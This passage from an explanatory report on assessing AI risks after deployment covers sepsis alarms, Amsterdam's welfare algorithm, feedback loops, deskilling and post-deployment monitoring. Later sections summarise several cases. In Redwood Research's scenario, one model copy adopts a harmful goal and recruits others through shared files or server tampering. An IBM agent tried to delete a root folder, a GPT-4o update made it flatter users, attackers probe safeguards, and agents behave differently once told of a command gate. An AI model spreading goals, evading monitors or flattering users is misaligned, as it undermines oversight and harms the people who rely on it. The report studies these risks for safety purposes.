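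The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved investigation. The gap almost disappeared. In the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, officials wrote that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

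In a 2023 live pilot covering nearly 1,600 applications, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged too many people overall.

Label shift probably explains the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If that score meant a 56% chance of deserving investigation in the training data, and nothing else had changed, the calculation used for the sepsis score would put the chance among actual applicants at about 9%. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix with a higher threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

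Chance may explain some of the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants overall. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance in nearly one pilot in five. In its own evaluation, summarised in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city called the bias analysis inconclusive.

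In that evaluation, the model also seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the journalists found more investigations and hardly any improvement in accuracy. The journalists' two articles give conflicting accounts of whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. Without such a review, neither finding is reliable evidence of whether the model outperformed people. In November 2023 the responsible alderman stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own earlier analysis. The register entry now lists the algorithm as out of use but still includes the claims from before the pilot.

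### Were these failures of diligence?

A sceptic could say that these cases show carelessness rather than a limit on foresight, since an ordinary local trial would have exposed every problem. In *AI in the "Real World"*, Okolo (2020) argues this about Thailand, where she says nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights if the developers had consulted them earlier. Whether the sceptic is right depends on who could have known what.

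| Case | What the developer could have learned beforehand | What only the deployer held | What nobody could know without a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first model at Michigan | How well it predicted sepsis as doctors define it, using other hospitals' records | Its own sepsis rate and how early its doctors gave antibiotics | Whether alerts would change treatment |
| Thai clinics | That dim photographs and slow connections would cause trouble | The lighting, the connection and the distance to a specialist | How many photographs would fail at full pace, and what nurses would do then |
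| Smart Check (the city held both roles) | That the training cases were unlike daily work, and that reweighting widened the gap for parents | Who was applying now, and the caseworkers' own bias | Whom the reweighted model would wrongly flag among new applicants |

Hospitals could largely have caught the problems with Epic's first model before deployment. Wong, Otles and colleagues needed only stored scores and patient records, so any hospital with similar data could have made the same check before letting the alerts reach staff. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly skip this check.

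The Thai case is more mixed. One visit with a camera and a laptop would have revealed the dark rooms and slow connections. But Okolo also says that Google's researchers did fieldwork before deployment, and problems remained. Beede and colleagues studied the system before it was widely used, so their study was itself the kind of local trial the sceptic recommends. Researchers could see how a hurried nurse would respond to a rejected image only once the system was rejecting images from real patients.

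Amsterdam is the hardest case to blame on a lack of diligence. The city ran a local trial without real-world consequences, found a bias and corrected it, but the corrected model behaved differently on new applicants in the pilot. More diligence would have helped in places. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, had warned in a letter that equal treatment by migration background could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women. But the city could not have predicted from either point which way the model would be biased in the pilot.

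So the objection is a good argument for local trials. It gives less support to the developer's assessment before release, because a local trial needs the deployer's data, staff and permission. In Amsterdam, the decisive evidence came from a pilot with real consequences for applicants, which is already a form of deployment.

### What silent trials and staged rollouts catch

In a silent trial, the system runs on live data but staff do not see its output. The hospital can learn whether readings arrive on time, how many alarms the system would raise, and which threshold suits its patients. It can also judge accuracy more reliably than after launch, because staff who see an alarm may order more tests and antibiotics, and studies often use those orders to decide who had sepsis.

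Such a trial takes longer where sepsis is rare. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly 60 patients with sepsis. The trial must therefore include about 600 patients if 10% have sepsis, or 3,000 if 2% do. Checking groups such as dialysis patients separately requires many more.

A silent trial also misses problems that depend on how people react to the system. It would have exposed the Epic model's missed cases, and probably Thailand's unusable photographs, but not the nurses' attempts to edit them or the patients' lost working days. Its results also apply only to the version tested. Amsterdam's trial tested the first model, and investigators re-examined only the applications that model had flagged. When the reweighted model flagged different people, the city had no new investigations to compare those results with.

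Hospitals cannot always arrange a silent trial, in which a model runs without showing its alerts to clinicians. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently side by side, but the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care and could not switch them off.

A staged rollout starts with a few wards or clinics and expands if the results are good. It lets the hospital see how staff respond to the tool, and limits the number of people harmed if they respond badly. The hospital needs to compare these sites with similar ones that don't have the tool, or it may credit the tool with an improvement that had another cause. Results from early sites can also be misleading, since the first ward to volunteer may have the most enthusiastic staff.

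Small rollout stages also miss rare harms. If 1,600 patients have no serious incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 530, by the rule of three (95% confidence). Other problems appear only at scale. A specialist who can handle extra referrals from one clinic may not be able to handle them from every clinic in a province. A short rollout will also miss harms that build up over long use.

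A rollout is a safeguard only if someone is prepared to end it. Amsterdam decided in advance to judge Smart Check on bias and on whether it outperformed caseworkers, and the alderman had the authority to stop it. The rollout was stopped even though the project team wanted about another year of testing.

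## How use itself creates new risks

Even in a careful local trial, staff are still new to the system. Over months of daily use, people change how they work because of it, and some of those changes create risks that did not exist at release, so no earlier test could have observed them directly.

### When a prediction changes its own outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a sepsis alarm is supposed to change the outcome it predicts. A nurse sees the alarm, a doctor orders antibiotics, and the patient may never become seriously ill. Perdomo and colleagues set out the general theory of this effect, called performative prediction, in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift that results from putting the model into use. The effect occurs only if someone acts on the prediction, as hospitals intend to when they buy sepsis tools, so *When Predictions Shape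 Reality* (2026) slightly overstates the case by saying that it occurs whenever a model's predictions concern people.

Suppose that 100 patients a year show a certain pattern of readings, and that 40 of them would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. The tool rates their risk at 40%. It sounds an alarm for any risk of 15% or more, so nurses respond, and prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of the 40. The year's records therefore show 100 patients with this pattern and only 10 cases of sepsis. If the company retrains the tool on those records alone, the new version rates the risk at 10%, which is too low to trigger the alarm. Without the alarm, 40 patients develop sepsis the following year. A third version, retrained on that year's records, rates the risk at 40% and sounds the alarm again.

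*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. In this example, using the full history would only delay the problem. If the company starts with one year of records from before the tool, the estimate falls from 40% to 25% after a year of alarms and to 20% after two. After six years it drops below 15%, and the alarm stops.

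Feedback also misleads anyone who checks the tool's accuracy. After the first year, a reviewer would find 40 predicted cases and 10 actual ones, and might conclude that the tool exaggerates the risk fourfold. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a "victim of its own success". The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, so a hospital could switch off a tool that is saving patients.

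Other loops make a bad prediction look right. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model estimates that a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure has a 9% chance of survival. Doctors use a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body only when the chance is at least 10%, so this patient goes without it and dies. As similar patients also go untreated and die, the retrained model lowers its estimate for them to zero. The records match the model's predictions throughout, so nothing in them would prompt a review.

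Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects with data from 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems. HealthDay (2023) reports that a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining, and that no method of updating worked in every situation. One model can also make another's data unreliable, as ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) explains. If the sepsis alarms lead doctors to give more fluids, a separate model that predicts kidney injury will be used on patients unlike those in its training data. These results come from a simulation, and the damage in a real hospital would depend on how strongly its staff respond to the predictions.

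The company can't avoid the problem by never retraining. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* also cites simulations of sudden changes such as the COVID-19 pandemic, in which retrained sepsis models outperformed unchanged ones.

A better approach is to account for treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. Nobody can observe how a patient who received extra treatment would have fared without it. Checking the estimate only on the remaining patients can also mislead, because staff tend to give extra treatment to those at highest risk. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly choosing which wards or hospitals use a model, which gives a fair comparison but takes time and money. They also recommend measuring how consistently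 clinicians follow a model's recommendations. The sepsis company would therefore need to know what staff did after each alarm, because if the hospital sent only readings and outcomes, better responses by nurses would make the tool look worse.

### Reliance and lost skill

The sample line in the sepsis tool's risk register relies on nurses continuing to check patients by hand. Suppose the tool catches 80 of every 100 sepsis cases and nurses catch half of the other 20, so 10 go unnoticed. After a year of mostly reliable alarms, the nurses may look less closely and catch only a quarter of the cases the tool misses. Then 15 cases go unnoticed, and the residual risk has risen by half even though the software hasn't changed.

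Some of this effect is immediate, because people defer to a suggestion in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. In another experiment, wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI. A developer can test for this before release by deliberately including wrong suggestions in an experiment. Loss of skill is harder to study in advance because it develops over a period of regular use.

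The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas in late 2021. After that, the tool was on some days and off on others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the tool was introduced and three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

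Before the centres had the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). After it was introduced, the rate in examinations without it was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. In examinations with the tool, the rate was 25.3%, still lower than before it was introduced.

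The study can't show that AI caused the fall. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

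The details give further reasons for caution. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Most of the decline also came from the five women among the doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

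van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, accept that doctors practise a task less when a tool takes it over, but argue that this frees attention for other work. In their view it becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

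A Norwegian trial has since tested the question differently, following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
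|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after the tool's removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure in the Polish study was 0.69, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting loss of that size, at least for these six doctors and this measure.

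Both results could still be right, because the Polish doctors used AI on some days but not others, whereas the Norwegian measurements came after the tool was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A temporary loss would still matter to a hospital, because a computer failure removes the tool suddenly, when staff are most used to having it.

Longer studies have not resolved the disagreement. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that Okumura and colleagues observed a single centre for three years and found no decline in detection without AI. It also notes that the research team included developers of the tool. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that examinations without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those with it,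 which could mean that the tool draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. The researchers matched the patients rather than assigning them at random, so hidden differences between the groups might also explain the gap.

Good results with an AI tool are weak evidence of skill without it. In a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities that received an AI device and fell slightly elsewhere. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports an accompanying editorial's warning that the device could hide trainees' weaknesses until someone removed it. Similarly, a hospital that counts only the sepsis cases caught with its tool running would not know how well its staff detect sepsis without it.

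### New purposes and people who adapt

People also use AI systems for purposes that the developer did not plan for. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude, its general-purpose chatbot, involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

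Any developer could have guessed that some people would confide in a chatbot, but it was much harder to estimate how many would, and in what state of mind, before the product had users. Without that estimate, a developer can't judge whether a fault in the replies would affect a few people or many thousands.

Hospital staff could start using the sepsis tool for a new purpose without anyone deciding on the change. Suppose a ward short of beds begins to send patients home earlier if the tool has not raised an alarm. The company tested the tool as an extra warning, a role in which it can miss one sepsis case in five and still help. When staff treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety, the missed patients lose the checks that would have protected them, so each error does more harm even though the error rate is the same.

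Staff may also adjust what they enter. If a doubtful temperature reading usually sets off a false alarm, a busy nurse may wait to record it until a second measurement confirms it. Doing this once is sensible, but doing it habitually delays the readings the tool depends on. The company's tests would not show this delay because they used old records, made before anyone had a reason to wait.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* counts attacks on a model as another form of performative prediction, because attackers deliberately adapt to a deployed model by looking for small input changes that produce a different result. A safeguard that blocks 99% of known attacks may therefore protect much less than the figure suggests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers can do better, because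 they learn from each refusal and share what works. When the developer blocks a successful method, attackers look for another, so a test built from last year's attacks gradually comes to cover abandoned methods.

### Changes made after release

The system in use a year after release may differ from the one the company assessed. Developers update models, sometimes with unintended effects, as when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Deployers also change systems by connecting new tools or data. Changes can even come from third parties. If the hospital's records vendor starts sending blood results in hourly batches, the sepsis tool will work with older readings, even though neither the company nor the hospital has changed it.

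A deployer may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the deployer's own data. This can reduce risk. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites a study in which fine-tuning on data from new hospitals helped preserve the accuracy of a model that predicts deaths. But fine-tuning produces a new model, so the company's original test results no longer apply to it. If the local records contain the feedback problem described above, the hospital will train that problem into the model.

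A change can have the largest effects when the system is an agent that works towards a goal over many steps. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers about the agents they were building. Ten warned that an agent's connections to other systems could give attackers new ways in, or let the agent itself damage those systems. One developer's IT agent came to the security team's attention for "trying to find and delete root folder".

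Nineteen of the developers worried about inaccuracy, which grows more serious as errors build up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 36% of the time. A company that assessed the agent on single steps would need to reassess it when a customer gave it longer tasks.

Most of the available controls limit the agent's freedom, for example by making it ask permission or restricting its access. Lee and colleagues point out that these limits make agents less useful, and that the developers lacked reliable ways to check whether the controls worked. The interviews covered only people at one company who had already worked on such risks, so they show what developers concerned about these risks see, not how often agents cause harm.

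In the sepsis example, suppose the company adds a general-purpose model that summarises a patient's record for the nurse. At first, a wrong summary can only mislead the nurse, who may notice the mistake. If the hospital later lets the same model order blood tests, the mistake can directly affect which tests are ordered. The company assumed a human reader when it rated the risk of a wrong summary, and the hospital has removed that condition of use by changing a permission.

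### Misalignment that spreads during use

A more speculative risk is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Developers look for misalignment before release and often treat the result as valid for the whole period of use. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* disputes that assumption. It deals mainly with AI companies' internal use of their models, where many copies of a model may work on the same code.

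In this argument, a model has mostly harmless goals when it is deployed. In a rare situation, perhaps when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real task, one copy adopts a harmful long-term goal. Tests may miss this because they don't include such situations. The long-term goal gives that copy a reason to recruit others, since more copies working towards it make success more likely. To recruit them, it could leave instructions in shared code or memory files, or tamper with the servers that run the model. Harmful behaviour could also spread without any planning, because a model may continue a pattern of behaviour it finds in its input.

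Redwood Research argues that a goal adopted in one session could influence many others through changes to the model's input or to the software that runs it. Without such changes, the goal should end with the session, because each copy of a current model sees only its own input. Redwood also considers this route easier than the more familiar one, in which a model conceals harmful goals throughout training and testing, since a model whose goals change only after release has nothing to conceal beforehand.

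A calculation with invented numbers shows why tests before release reveal so little here. Suppose one session in 100,000 goes wrong, and each affected session passes the problem on to 0.9 others on average. Each outbreak then dies out after about ten sessions. If the average is 1.1 instead, an outbreak that does not die out early keeps growing, and after 50 rounds the expected number of newly affected sessions is more than 100 for every one at the start. A test of 10,000 separate sessions would most likely contain no failures. Even a much larger test could measure only how often the problem starts. How far it spreads depends on which files and memories the organisation running the system lets the copies share.

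The evidence for the full scenario is thin. Redwood Research's main precedent is the period when Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. In that case odd behaviour spread, but no model was covertly pursuing a plan. Redwood Research's essay calls consistent, deliberate misalignment by this route quite unlikely for the models of the time, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. Redwood Research expects those obstacles to weaken as models improve, so it argues that a company cannot rely on the absence of trouble in earlier releases.

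Of the company reports that Redwood Research examined, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed the spread of misalignment during use. Redwood Research largely agreed with that analysis but found that the report's overall conclusions did not reflect it. It wants risk reports to treat spread as a separate route to harm and to assess whether a model's goals will stay stable throughout its use. This modest request seems reasonable even for readers who doubt the scenario, because simpler errors can spread the same way. If a summary wrongly records that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the model reads its own earlier summaries the next day, it can repeat the mistake as the patient moves between wards, even if it has no harmful goal.

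### What a developer could have listed in advance

For most of these mechanisms, a developer could have predicted the kind of problem but not its size.

| Mechanism | What the sepsis company could write down before release | What only use could show |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Treatment after an alarm will distort later records | How many cases the alarms prevent |
| Lost skill | Nurses may check patients less carefully | How much they miss, and how quickly they recover |
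| New purposes | Staff may use the score for other decisions | Which decisions, and how many patients they affect |
| Adversaries | People may look for ways around a safeguard | Which methods succeed, and how widely they spread |
| Changes after release | An update or new connection may invalidate the tests | What the new parts will be, and how they interact |
| Spread between copies | Errors or unintended goals may pass through shared files | How often one session affects another |

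Lost skill is a risk that people foresaw but could not measure. Budzyń and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about it in 2019, six years before their study appeared, and researchers still disagree about how large it is. Researchers also described the feedback problem in medical prediction well before theorists named it in 2020.

Other risks could not have been usefully listed in advance. A company can always write "staff may find new uses", but that is too vague for anyone to rate the risk or choose a safeguard. A useful entry would say that staff on a crowded ward will treat the absence of an alarm as permission to send patients home, and someone has to think of that first. Even an imaginative reviewer cannot foresee an interaction with software that does not yet exist. Catalogues of known risks help, but they have gaps. Lee and colleagues identified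 ten risks in their interviews, and the published catalogue they used as a baseline did not fully cover three of them, including the build-up of errors over many steps.

Which group a risk falls into depends partly on how much effort goes into looking for it. A few days with nurses and bed managers might have revealed the early discharges, but consultation could not have revealed an attack method that nobody had invented. The company can tell the hospital what to count for the risks it can name. A likelihood score for the other risks would be guesswork, and the hospital needs a way for staff to report events that the register doesn't cover.

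## How post-deployment review revises a risk assessment

Post-deployment review uses evidence from the wards to correct the risk register. The reviewers measure a baseline, collect signals, and decide in advance which ones should start an investigation. Their findings may change a risk's rating and call for action, and both must then be recorded in the register.

### Baseline and signals

A baseline is a set of measurements from a period when the system is working acceptably. During the silent trial, the hospital could measure how many sepsis cases the tool catches and how old the readings are when the tool uses them. Once the alarms are live, the hospital could also measure how quickly nurses respond.

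Published research seldom provides a baseline for patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The other devices may work well, but a hospital that buys one cannot compare its own results with an expected benefit.

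*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many possible measurements into six categories. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people. The last column of the table below applies the categories to the sepsis tool.

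| Category | Question | Possible measurement at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sepsis cases that set off an alarm |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Hours in which the tool produced no scores |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | Share of alarms that nurses answer, and how fast |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Unauthorised changes to records or settings |
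| Compliance | Does its use follow the rules? | Uses outside the approved purpose |
| Large-scale impacts | Do people benefit overall? | Sepsis deaths, and the care of other patients |

A larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature concerned human factors, and a smaller share concerned security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The comments came from invited participants and the team's own notes, so they indicate what practitioners worry about but don't measure how common each problem is.

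Once the sepsis tool is running, evidence about its risks comes from logs, patient outcomes, complaints and incident reports. Reviewers can find late readings in the logs within hours, but they need patient outcomes to tell whether a patient had sepsis, and those take days or weeks. Complaints may bring up a problem that nobody thought to log, such as the tool's alarm sounding like the one on the drip pumps.

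Automated monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share in a hospital could be quite different, but a review based only on logs will have gaps. In the United States, ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, now asks clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. It investigates the reports and sends its findings to the people who submitted them.

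Near misses can easily go unreported. If the tool misses a case of sepsis but a nurse recognises it, the patient is unharmed and nobody has an obvious reason to file a report. But the event is direct evidence about two entries in the register, the tool's miss rate and the nurses' manual checks. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

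### From trigger to record

A trigger is a rule, written in advance, that sets which results start an investigation. The hospital might investigate whenever more than 5% of a week's scores are based on readings over an hour old, or whenever a patient dies of sepsis without an alarm. Lowering the threshold speeds up the response but wastes more staff time on chance variation. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that organisations often had no clear plan for what to do after detecting an anomaly.

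Suppose the share of late readings reaches 12% one week. Possible causes include a fault in the records software, a change in how the vendor sends data, and a habit on one ward. The investigators need to know which version of the tool was running, what data it had at the time and what staff did next. They also need to know the organisation's history, such as recent changes to permissions or procedures. Here, they find that almost all the late readings come from the night shift, where nurses share two computers and enter their readings at the end of a round.

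The hospital therefore raises the likelihood of a missed alarm on night shifts from 2 to 4, as in the earlier register example. It also has to check the safeguard on the same line of the register. The notice about old readings does little to reduce the risk if night nurses seldom look at the screen that shows it. A review can also lower a rating or add a hazard that nobody had listed.

The simplest action is to fix the cause, here by buying more computers. Until they arrive, the hospital may want to restrict the tool. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on a large AI model already in use, most of which have an equivalent on hospital wards.

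| Restriction | Example for a large AI model | Counterpart for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups | Turn the tool off on wards with late readings |
| Frequency | Cap the number of outputs per hour | Limit repeat alarms for the same patient |
| Features | Filter the outputs | Keep the alarms but switch off written summaries |
| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Forbid staff to treat silence as grounds for discharge |
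| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market | Switch the tool off and return to manual checks |

Restrictions can also do harm, because people come to depend on a system. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented company that raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. Users then build agents that run continuously, and journalists discover that some of them are helping to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and contacts other safety-critical customers about switching to a backup. The hospital would likewise need to restore manual checks before turning the tool off.

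The paper organises this work into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. It deals with catastrophic risks, and only with models run on computers the developer controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called such models "impossible to retract". Even a developer that can withdraw a model may hesitate, because doing so reduces revenue, harms its reputation and may send customers to a less careful competitor.

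Somebody also needs the authority to act. At a conference in November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide who has it before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the device at once, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to bring back. A night nurse might have the authority to override the device, and a senior doctor to suspend it. Declaring it safe may require the company's help if the fault lies in its software.

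The last step is to record the old and new ratings, the evidence, the action, the person responsible, and a test of whether the action worked, such as four weeks with late readings below 5%. Those four weeks can also serve as the new baseline. If the record holds only the current rating, a later reviewer can't tell whether a score of 4 reflects a measured problem or somebody's caution.

### Scheduled reviews and reviews after a change

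A hospital can review the tool on fixed dates, after an incident, or when something in the system changes. Scheduled reviews help detect slow drift. If sensitivity falls by half a percentage point a month, no single month will look alarming, but a yearly comparison will show a fall of six points. With scheduled reviews alone, though, an update installed the day after a quarterly review could run for three months before anyone examined it.

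Few leading AI developers commit to a testing schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 developers, and seven got 10% or less on stating how often they would test their models' capabilities. The South Korean company Naver got 90% for its policy of testing every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold.

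An organisation can review a planned change before it takes effect, which it can't do with an incident. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how far an AI agent's existing logs can be used to determine the risk of changing the agent. In the study, the agent proposes commands on a computer and a second model scores each command for risk. A gate then runs the command, ends the session, or refuses the command and lets the agent try something else.

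Suppose the current gate allows every command, and one logged session has four commands with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A proposed gate would end the session at any score above 0.94. The first two commands would run as before, so the log is reliable until the third, where the new gate would end the session. If the log records when harm occurred, the reviewer can see whether the new gate would have prevented it. The gate would have prevented harm from the fourth command but not from the second.

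Many logs record that a session ended in harm but not when the harm occurred. In the experiments, leaving out the timing raised the highest harm rate that the team could not rule out by as much as 2.5 times. Logging more sessions in the same way would not help, because those logs would also lack the timing.

A gate that refuses a command and lets the agent continue is harder to assess. The old gate never refused anything, so no log contains the agent's response to a refusal. Zhao and colleagues could not tell from 7,200 logged sessions on an isolated test computer alone whether either of two such gates was acceptable. They then reran only the sessions that the new gate would have interrupted, starting each from a saved copy of the computer at the point of refusal. The reruns led to the same two decisions as live tests, with about half as many calls to the agent.

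The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new gate. When the researchers told the agent about a gate, their predictions failed. They also counted rule violations in a sandbox, which are much easier to recognise than harm to a patient.

The hospital would face this problem if it had let the summarising model order blood tests and now wanted a nurse to approve each order. Past orders would show how many approval requests to expect, but not how the model responds to a refusal. It might drop the request, repeat it, or order a different test. To find out safely, the hospital would have to rerun past cases, which it could do only if it had started saving enough information before anyone proposed the change.

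### How many cases it takes to confirm a decline

Suppose that the tool used to catch 80% of sepsis cases and now catches 70%. A hospital that wants to confirm this has to distinguish a real decline from a run of difficult patients. By the usual standards, its test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real decline 80% of the time. With an old sensitivity of p₀ and a new one of p₁, the number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is approximately

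n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.458)² ÷ 0.01, or about 137 cases.

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Confirmed cases needed | One hospital with 10 cases a month | Twenty such hospitals together |
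|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | about 530 | almost four and a half years | under three months |
| 70% | 137 | nearly 14 months | about three weeks |
| 60% | 36 | under four months | under a week |

During those 137 cases, the tool misses about 14 patients whom it would once have caught. If 20 hospitals each wait for their own proof, the tool misses about 270 such patients in total. By pooling their data, the hospitals could reach the same conclusion after about 14 missed patients among them.

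The figure of 137 applies only if the original 80% is known exactly. If the hospital has to estimate the old sensitivity from a sample, it needs about 293 cases from before the decline and 293 from after it. A hospital that repeats a 5% test ten times as its cases accumulate will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time, so it needs a stricter threshold for each test.

A hospital can start investigating before it has confirmation. With ten cases a month and a sensitivity of 80%, it should expect two misses. Five or more would occur by chance in only about 3% of months, so five misses would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If sensitivity were 70%, the chance would rise to 15% a month, and the trigger would take six or seven months on average to go off. At 80%, it would go off falsely about once every two and a half years, which is tolerable if the investigation takes a few days.

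Pooled data can hide a drop in sensitivity at one site. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% at one hospital and stays at 80% at the other 19, the combined figure is 78%. Confirming that two-point drop would take about 3,200 cases, or 16 months of pooled data. The affected hospital could confirm its own drop with about a dozen cases, in little more than a month. A shared system therefore has to report each site's results as well as the total. All the sites must also define sepsis the same way, which Epic and the University of Michigan did not.

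The FDA has begun to support shared monitoring. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. Two weeks earlier, according to Health Data Management, Schabacker had described the work as developing a framework with help from US hospitals, but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish dashboards. Yesil also calls the project a nationwide, real-time surveillance system, which is a bolder description than Schabacker's. The project has not yet produced results by which to judge it.

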